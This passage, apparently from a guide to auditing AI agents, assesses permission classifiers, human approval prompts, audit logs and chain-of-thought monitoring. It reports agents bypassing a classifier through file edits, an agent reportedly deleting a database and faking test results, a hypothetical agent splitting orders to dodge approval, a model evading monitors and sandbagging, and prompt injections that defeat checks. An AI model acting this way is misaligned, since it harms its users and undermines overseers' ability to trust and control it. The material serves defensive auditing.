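Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, which it used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
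|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also increases misses. It examines only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release a harmful action but can't catch one that the first stage passed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no wording that did more good than harm. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement on running with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

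The figure of 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52, which is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.094 to 0.297,

or roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is odd because no whole number of misses out of 52 gives that percentage (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Anthropic doesn't explain it.

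The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample of all overeager actions, but they include only those that somebody noticed. As with the fraud survey, unnoticed harm is missing, and it may well be harder for a classifier to recognise too. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which could make the results better than they would be on new cases. The true miss rate on its employees' work could therefore be above 30%, although nothing published shows that it is.

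In August 2026 Anthropic published a later test, in the same post that compares auto mode with 1,053 human testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

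The miss rates of 17%, 12% and 7% don't show steady progress, because the first comes from a different kind of case. The 17% is for helpful agents that went too far, where the hard part is deciding what the user agreed to. The other two are for attacks that Apollo designed to be malicious, which leave less room for confusion about consent. The kind of case makes a large difference even with the same classifier, which in March missed 17% of one kind and 5.7% of another. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, and it doesn't give the number of attacks, so outsiders can't compute a confidence interval.

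The results on attacks that Apollo withheld are more informative, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier against them. The improved version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement carried over to new attacks. But it also missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. An update that improves average performance can still make a classifier miss attacks it used to catch, which is another reason to retest after each update.

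A company should rely more on isolation than on a classifier to stop someone who deliberately tries to get a harmful action through. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Anthropic takes the same view of auto mode.

### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest published miss rate for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in April 2026 and found that auto mode let through 81% of the harmful actions (95% interval 74% to 87%). They counted an action as harmful if it affected something outside what the user had authorised.

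The four types of task were deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting faulty services and removing old stored files. The wording of the requests ranged from exact ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") to vague ("my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention"). Within each type, Ji and colleagues also varied how many items the request covered and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. They ran everything in isolated containers with imitation tools. An AI model judged each of the 253 actions that changed something, using a fixed list of what each request authorised. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

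| Actions | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed | Harmless, passed | Harmless, blocked | Share of harmful actions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped it (93) | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 | 100% |
| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% |

Two things separate 81% from Anthropic's 17%. One is coverage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file in which the test system kept its data. The file was in the project folder, so the edit ran without reaching the classifier. The agent wasn't trying to evade anything and simply used the tool that was available. Of the 142 harmful actions, 91 reached the classifier, which is a coverage of 64%. The classifier missed 70.3% of those, and the formula from the first worked example gives the total:

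1 − 0.641 × (1 − 0.703) = 81%.

The cases also differed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed the items the user meant next to items with nearly identical names that belonged to someone else or were still in use. Telling them apart requires knowing what is on the system, but the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that would contain that information. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and included many kinds of overreach, some of them presumably much easier to spot.

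A rough calculation separates the effect of the coverage gap from that of the harder cases. If the classifier had missed only 17% of what it received in the stress test, the coverage gap alone would have raised the overall miss rate to 47%. If coverage had been complete, the harder cases alone would have raised it to 70%. Whichever factor is applied first, the choice of cases and any other differences between the tests together account for more than half of the increase.

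Ji and colleagues rightly warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's or applying it to ordinary use. File-removal tasks accounted for 84 of the 142 harmful actions and nearly all the harmful edits. Of the other 58 harmful actions, 37 (64%) passed. The effect of the edits also depends on the artificial setting, since editing a list on a programmer's laptop usually won't delete anything from a company's cloud storage. But some companies control their servers through files in a project folder, and there an edit can be as consequential as a command.

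The false alarms are as worrying as the misses. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it received, or 32%, so leniency alone does not explain its misses. Over all actions, the false-alarm rate rose from 9% on test systems to 35% on systems in real use, while the share of harmful actions passed fell only from 88% to 75%. The classifier blocked more actions on systems in real use but was not much better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely without checks.

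The extra information that Anthropic has since given the classifier may help with some of these cases, but the gap in coverage remained in October 2026. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests a more recent version of Claude Code, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier.

### Measuring coverage

A company can't learn a guardrail's coverage from the guardrail's own log, because actions that avoided the guardrail aren't in it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compares the log with a second record from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open files, start other programs or use the network. The tool classifies an action as checked if it passed a point where the guardrail makes decisions, as bypassed if it took effect without passing one, and as prevented if something else,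 such as a network filter, blocked it.

They list 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. In its simplest form, a gateway, which is a network checkpoint between the agent and its tools, covers one path, the tool calls that pass through it. Permission checks built into the agent's own software cover five. A control in the kernel could in principle cover 13. Five of the paths escape every arrangement except the kernel control. It could cover four of these, including programs that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended. It covers the fifth, work the agent hands to the computer's scheduler, only if it monitors the right events when that work eventually runs.

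To test this, they replayed 15 fixed actions, with no AI model choosing them, and compared the two records. Before each run, they sent the control an action it had to refuse, and started only after it had refused and logged the refusal. When a control reported a block, they checked the kernel's record to confirm that the action had not happened. An auditor would recognise both steps as good practice, because a control's own log is not independent evidence that it worked.

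Permission checks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without a check in every run. The gateway gave the company more detail about calls it was already checking but covered no additional actions. The kernel control in the test also missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored only some of the events available to it. A kernel control also has less context for judging an action. It may record that a program opened a file, but not which tool call led to this or what the user had asked for. The best combination is probably a control in the agent's software, which has that context, and kernel monitoring to detect actions that control misses.

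These results show where gaps can occur, but not what share of a particular deployment's actions is checked, because an agent might send 99% of its work along one path and never use ten of the others. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 paths and worked out the rest by analysis. They classified Claude Code from its documentation, and they give its file edits as an example of a path that permission checks in the agent's software don't cover. That seems too pessimistic for its ordinary mode, which asks before it modifies files. "Checked" means only that the control had a chance to decide, whether or not it decided correctly.

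### The guardrail step of the example

The agent in the running example takes 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that checked every action with Anthropic's March error rates would block 83 harmful actions and let 17 run. It would also block 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000. The table shows how much the result changes with the figures the company uses.

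| Assumption | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone, full coverage | 7 | 85,000 |
| Both stages, full coverage | 17 (interval 9 to 30) | 4,000 |
| Both stages, 90% coverage | 25 | 3,600 |
| Rates from the stress test | 81 | 198,000 |

The second row is a reasonable starting point for planning, but its error rates come from programmers' work, not from an agent that buys office chairs. The last row suggests what could happen to an agent that regularly gets ambiguous requests with near-identical targets. It isn't a forecast, since few agents get only requests like that.

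The first two rows show that the classifier's second stage lets through about 81,000 more harmless actions a month, along with about 10 more harmful ones. Almost any company would accept that if the harmful actions were overpriced orders. But if one of them could delete the customer database, the company might prefer to use only the strict first stage for the few tools that can do so.

The 4,000 false alarms are also less of a burden than they appear, because when auto mode blocks an action by mistake, the agent usually finds another way to do the job and nobody has to intervene. The number of blocks isn't a measure of success, though, since only about 2% of blocks in the second row of the table stop anything harmful. Anthropic nevertheless reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is doing real work.

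Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it more chances to do harm, so the miss rate per action understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying. If it tried three variations of the same harmful action, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 43% (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts similarly and the agent has instructions not to work around a block.

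## Human approval before an action runs

Human approval is the manual form of preventive control. When an agent proposes certain kinds of action, its software pauses and shows a person what the agent is about to do. For the purchasing agent, the prompt might read "Create order: vendor 5512, office chairs, €4,300. Allow?" The action runs if the person approves. After a refusal, the agent has to try something else or stop. Many systems also offer a "don't ask again" button, which approves later actions of the same type in advance.

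Human approval looks strong in design because a person can have information that isn't available to a rule or classifier, such as that the office is closing next month and needs no chairs. Its operating effectiveness depends on whether the approver uses that information, and the measurements so far are discouraging.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic compared its classifier with people who answer permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester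 approved it.

The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%, and missed the rest. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the testers' refusal rate is about 12% to 16%.

Testers also refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that came after 50 or more prompts, compared with about 17% of those that came early, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the command appeared. If the testers who saw the most prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, fatigue accounts for only part of the drop. Fatigue also can't be the main cause of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands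 even early on.

The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. It hasn't listed the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose if a command wiped the test machine. (Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have pushed the other way and made them more careful.)

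The swapped-in commands probably also favoured the classifier, because they didn't test its main weakness, judging what the user agreed to. A developer knows what she meant by "clean up the PR", so she should have an advantage there. The 86% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often an engineer guarding her own company's database would miss a dangerous action, but it is still good evidence that a company can't assume an approval prompt will stop such an action just because someone has to answer it.

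Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode and may use the two modes for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

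### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are approving requests without reading them, though they may well be. In the running example, one action in 10,000 is harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests, and one who never reads anything would approve 100%. Nobody could use these rates to tell the two reviewers apart without knowing which requests were harmful.

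Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But users can reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they had in mind, which means the 39% measures engagement rather than how well they detect harm.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

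Developers who review code carefully seem almost as likely as developers overall to approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did. An auditor would therefore learn little about how a company's engineers handle approval requests from how thoroughly they review code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests that still reached them.

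An auditor wouldn't learn much from a log of approvals either, since a recorded click doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the action. A company could get better evidence by using Anthropic's method on its own staff, occasionally replacing a real approval prompt with a harmful-looking one that runs nothing and counting how often they refuse.

### When people refuse harmful actions

People make better approval decisions when they have few to make, when the stakes are visible, and when the prompt gives them enough information to judge the action. The evidence is strongest for providing enough information and mixed for limiting the number of decisions.

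Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach. Participants who decided on every action refused 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but under much easier conditions. The prompts described everyday actions in plain language, the simulation took under two and a half minutes, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused.

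A second group saw only 10 prompts, because a model had already approved 8 harmless actions. They refused 53.9% of the overreach, so there is no sign that fewer prompts helped, although even 18 are probably too few to tire anyone. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide most actions by prompt. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Participants may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's results don't establish the reason.

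Commercial products don't make it easy to choose a sensible number of approval prompts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control.

Visible stakes have a clearer effect on how people review actions. Of the people in Yan's study who decided on everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But knowing in general that the work is dangerous doesn't have the same effect. Wu and colleagues found that, for six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported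 approving without close review more often than others did.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Its 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had manipulated, and weren't told to expect this. They rated a medical assistant as the most dangerous of nine scenarios but rarely noticed the attack on it. Overall, fewer than one in ten noticed anything wrong after a single warning at the start, and about a quarter did when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output. Technical experts did no better than other users. Li and colleagues link such failures partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for its three groups, so only the broad pattern is reliable. It also measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they approved an action.

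An approval prompt can be accurate and still leave out what makes the action harmful. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall under both).

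### Prompts that show consequences

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much context helps in deciding whether to approve an action. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send the company's auditor summary totals only. A malicious note in a vendor's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the report's filename is unremarkable. Only someone who knows the user's original instruction and what the agent put in the report can see the harm.

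Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
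| The same facts, arranged around what the action would do | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People did equally badly with the last two displays on violations that depended on several linked steps, approving 7 of 30 with each.

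These miss rates are probably lower than a company would see in practice. Half of the requests in the test were harmful, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. The last display also always stated the consequences correctly. In real use, software has to work them out, and in a separate test their software raised an alert for 89% of violations. A reviewer who trusts the display would probably approve many of the rest.

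A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's steps increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. A company that changes its approval prompts should therefore count the harmful requests its reviewers miss rather than asking them whether they feel better informed.

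### Plans, drafts and second approvers

Reviewing a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one that people seem to take seriously. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve "Order chairs for the new office from an approved vendor", and the agent could then order 430 chairs instead of 43.

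A company can add checkpoints during the task to catch such errors. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This is evidence that checkpoints save work, but it doesn't show that they prevent harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends scaling the checks to the impact of the action, so that low-risk steps need only logging and a later check, while high-impact ones need a preview or explicit approval. It also favours drafts and dry runs where the task allows them. A draft order, for example, would let the reviewer see the 430 chairs before the order goes to the vendor.

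Under two-person approval, an agent's high-risk action runs only if two people approve it. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they require additional human review for high-risk changes, but the survey didn't measure whether this catches more harm. If individual reviews are poor, two reviewers may still miss most dangerous commands. For example, if two people each refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, independently of each other, at least one of them would refuse about 25% (1 − 0.864²). Real reviewers aren't independent if they see the same uninformative prompt, and each may assume that the other has checked. A second approver is likely to help more if she gets different information, such as the user's original request, and doesn't know what the first one decided.

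For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on), Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves rather than rely on the classifier. This is consistent with its experiment, because an engineer who makes one such change a week, on a system she knows and will have to repair if it breaks, is in a very different position from a tester answering her fiftieth prompt.

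### The approval step of the example

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent has no classifier and sends all 1,000,000 monthly actions to people. Reviewing them at 16 seconds each takes more than 4,400 hours a month. If the reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, they refuse about 14 of the 100 harmful actions and approve the other 86. If they perform like the testers who had already seen 50 prompts, they approve about 95.

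The company could instead ask for approval only when the agent adds a vendor or places an order above €5,000. Suppose this covers 500 actions a month, 20 of them harmful, and the prompts show consequences in the way Hossain and colleagues tested. At the rates in that study, reviewers would refuse about 15 of the 20 harmful actions and about 68 harmless ones, and the work would take under five hours a month. They would approve the other 5 harmful actions, and the month's other 80 harmful actions would run without review, so about 85 would run in total.

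The two arrangements stop about the same number of harmful actions, but the second takes a tiny fraction of the work and stops the ones likely to cost the most. Its result depends on reviewers staying alert when only 4% of requests are harmful instead of half. If they refused only 5 of the 20 harmful requests, the company would still have some control over its largest orders for little work, but it would be wrong to tell an auditor that a person checks those orders.

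## What a deployment log must contain to serve as audit evidence

An auditor can find only what the system recorded, and many logs that engineers find adequate leave out information an auditor needs. For example, when an employee approves an agent's order above €5,000, an auditor can check her decision later only if the log contains the prompt she saw, her answer and the order the agent then placed.

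### Debugging logs and audit records

Engineers keep a debugging log to find out why a program failed. They can change its format whenever they like, record only some events to save space, and overwrite it after a week. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that current monitoring tools for agents assume that people can alter the log and that a single party both produces and reads it. Such a log works for debugging, but it isn't reliable evidence when the company and a customer disagree about what the agent did, or when an employee has something to hide.

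An audit record has four properties that a debugging log can do without:

- It has a fixed schema, meaning that every entry has the same fields, so an auditor can ask the same question of all of them.
- It is complete. Every action has an entry, including actions that failed or that a guardrail blocked.
- Nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace.
- Each entry links the action to the person, rule or other agent that authorised it.

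A log must include blocked actions because an auditor needs them to interpret what the agent did next. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the e-mail, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent e-mail, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

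Nian and colleagues also note that a check of whether an action complied with a rule can have three results: yes, no, or undecidable from the record. If the log's schema omits a field that a rule depends on, compliance with that rule is undecidable for every action, however many entries the log has. For example, a company that keeps no record of approvals can't show that any action was approved.

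A log's value as evidence also depends on what writes it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) has the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, write the log to a store that the agent can't change, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes a case on the programming platform Replit in which an agent reportedly deleted a live database and generated false test results that hid the damage. An auditor who had only the agent's account would have read the false results.

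### One tool call, field by field

The table shows what an audit record might contain for the €4,300 chair order, and which question an auditor couldn't answer without each field.

| Field | Entry for the chair order | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The office manager's request for 20 chairs, and the quotes the agent read | Did someone ask for this, or did an instruction hidden in a quote cause it? |
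| Proposed action | Create an order | What did the agent try to do before any control blocked or changed it? |
| Arguments | Vendor 5512, 20 chairs, €4,300 | Was the vendor on the approved list, and was the price below the approval limit? |
| Policy decision | Allowed, under version 14 of the rules | Did the guardrail run, and was it right under the rules then in force? |
| Output | Order confirmed, with the supplier's order number | Did the order go through, and on what terms? |
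| Timestamp | 10:42:07 on 3 March, by the harness's clock | Did any approval come before the action, and was it still valid? |
| Model version | The exact versions of the agent and of the guardrail's classifier | Do the company's earlier test results apply to this action? |
| Approver | None required; for larger orders, the employee's identity and the prompt she saw | Who authorised it, and what did that person know? |

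The approver field is the easiest to fill in badly. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, because anyone who can write to the log can type a name. Shah and Kathrotia would also record how many times the agent has used each approval. An agent that crashes after placing an order and restarts may place the order again under the same approval, and without a count the log would show two orders that both appear to be approved. When one agent hands work to another, the log must also show which agent made the request and how much authority it passed on.

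Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how missing fields limit what can be checked from a log. They used software to check recorded runs from three public collections of agent safety tests against five general rules, such as a ban on irreversible actions without prior approval. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs in one collection, 6 of 483 in another and 2 of 571 in the third. None of the collections had timestamps.

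Without approvals to look for, the software could only flag every action of a risky type. In the largest collection, it flagged 70.1% of the runs in which an attack had succeeded, but also 29.3% of the harmless ones. Using more of the record reduced false alarms. For bank transfers, a rule that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 44% of harmless runs. When the rule also checked whether the payee had appeared in earlier account data, it caught 70% and false alarms fell to 24%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell across 700 runs by a range of models.

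These collections are test data, and a company's own logs may well be better. But they show that adding an approver field to a log isn't enough, because the field will stay empty if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In the largest collection, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve its actions. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent has to ask before it changes a booking or an order. There, 52.5% of runs contained explicit permission before the change.

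A log of tool calls also misses much of what happens between them. When a conversation grows long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. If the user wrote "don't buy from vendor 5512" at the start and the summary omits it, a later order from that vendor looks ordinary in the log. Shah and Kathrotia recorded these summaries, notes saved to memory, tasks passed to other agents, and several other transfers of information. They tested the records on 240 runs, half with planted faults. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while the full record revealed 98.3%, and neither raised false alarms. Since they designed both the record and the test, the result shows which kinds of fault a tool-call log can miss, but not how often those faults occur in practice.

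### Hash chains and digital signatures

A company can make it hard to alter a log unnoticed by using a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string called its hash. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

1. The harness writes entry 1, the order for €4,300, and computes its hash.
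2. It writes entry 2, includes the hash of entry 1 in it, and computes the hash of the whole of entry 2. That hash goes into entry 3, and so on.
3. Someone later changes €4,300 to €430 in entry 1.
4. An auditor recomputes the hash of entry 1 and finds that it doesn't match the one stored in entry 2.

If the culprit also corrects entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the one in entry 3. Hiding the change means rewriting every later entry, but a computer can do this quickly, so a hash chain alone gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log. It also doesn't show that someone has deleted the most recent entries, unless another party holds a copy of one of them.

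Digital signatures make the log harder to rewrite. The harness holds a private key and uses it to sign each entry's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature belongs to its entry and was made with that private key. Someone without the private key can't produce valid signatures for a rewritten log. But the company has the key, so it can still rewrite its own log, and an attacker who takes over the harness may be able to use the key too.

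The remedy is for the company to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, such as every hour. It then can't rewrite anything older than the last deposit without creating a mismatch. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this with a Merkle tree. Their software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines and hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. They link each root to the previous one and publish the 32-byte result on a public blockchain. An auditor can then check one entry out of 1,024 with ten other hashes from its tree, without reading the other entries. A blockchain is worth the trouble mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that can't be overwritten.

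Overhead is not a major obstacle. In their tests, the system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. For an agent taking a million actions a month, that comes to about half a gigabyte and $23. Such protection still seems rare. Nian and colleagues found it in only two of the approaches they reviewed, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found little reporting of it in the 71 works surveyed in *From Agent Traces to Trust*.

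All these techniques protect entries only after the harness has written them. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. If the agent sends an order by a route the harness doesn't monitor, the order will be missing from the chain, but the chain will still be intact. An attacker who controls the computer can also write false entries with valid hashes and signatures from then on.

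A harness that accurately records what the agent reads can still record false information, because attackers can write some of that text. A hash chain would preserve the false information unchanged. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker as a known contact. It defeated the check on 94% of the bank transfers and 99% of the e-mails that the software had previously flagged. The attack stopped working when they changed the check to trust a contact only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made.

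### Testing whether the log is complete

To test whether a log is complete, an auditor starts from a source that the harness doesn't control and looks for each item in the log. Checking log entries against the source can show that the logged actions happened, but it can't reveal a missing entry.

Suppose the company's suppliers confirm 2,140 orders from the agent in March, and the log contains 2,137. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these totals, so the auditor matches individual order numbers and finds that five confirmed orders have no log entry and two logged orders have no confirmation. The two unconfirmed orders may have failed after the harness logged them. The five unlogged orders are more serious, although they are only 0.2% of the total. If the agent placed all five by e-mail, the harness doesn't record the agent's e-mail, and the agent may have used it for other things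 that no supplier would confirm.

Different sources reveal different gaps.

| Independent source | Missing entries it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplier's bill | Calls to the model that bypassed the harness, such as from a second copy of the agent | What the agent's tools did |
| Network records | Connections to outside addresses | Actions inside one computer, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |
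| Operating-system records | Programs started and files opened | What the user asked for |
| Suppliers' and banks' records | Orders and payments | Anything that didn't reach them |

Toyoda and colleagues used operating-system records in this way to find actions that had bypassed a guardrail. Such a record is useful only if it is independent. If the harness produces both records, it will leave the same action out of both. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to delete entries from the operating system's record.

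The auditor can also have the agent carry out 50 harmless tasks by different routes, without telling the people who run the log, and check that all 50 appear in it. This test covers only the routes the auditor thought of. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their design doesn't solve the problem of an attacker who steers the agent onto an unlogged route or floods the harness with events. Once the company in the example has dealt with the five orders, it might reasonably claim that its log includes every order its suppliers received. It would need other evidence to claim that the log includes every confidential file the agent read.

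### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can reveal things that a tool call doesn't. For example, an agent might write that it will split an €8,000 order into two so that neither needs approval. The two orders would look harmless in a log that contained only the actions.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. In 24 test environments, AI monitors tried to predict things about another model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a task. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that had only the actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But the reasoning revealed very little in one test of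 sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

An auditor can't assume that the written reasoning in a log describes what actually led to the action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

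OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and that it has found no sign of hidden messages in reasoning that looks ordinary. Still, the model's documentation calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Some safety experts worry more about later models. They told Fortune (2026) that Astra's design, which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, could set a precedent that leads to models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

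The model's reasoning is best treated like an employee's answer to an auditor's question, which is the weakest kind of audit evidence when it is reassuring. A written plan to split an order is good evidence of a violation, but a sensible explanation does little to show that an order was proper. An auditor can also question the model afterwards. OpenAI found that follow-up questions improved monitoring, but less so when the monitor received only the answers and not the new reasoning behind them. This requires the original conversation and the same model version, which is another reason to record both.

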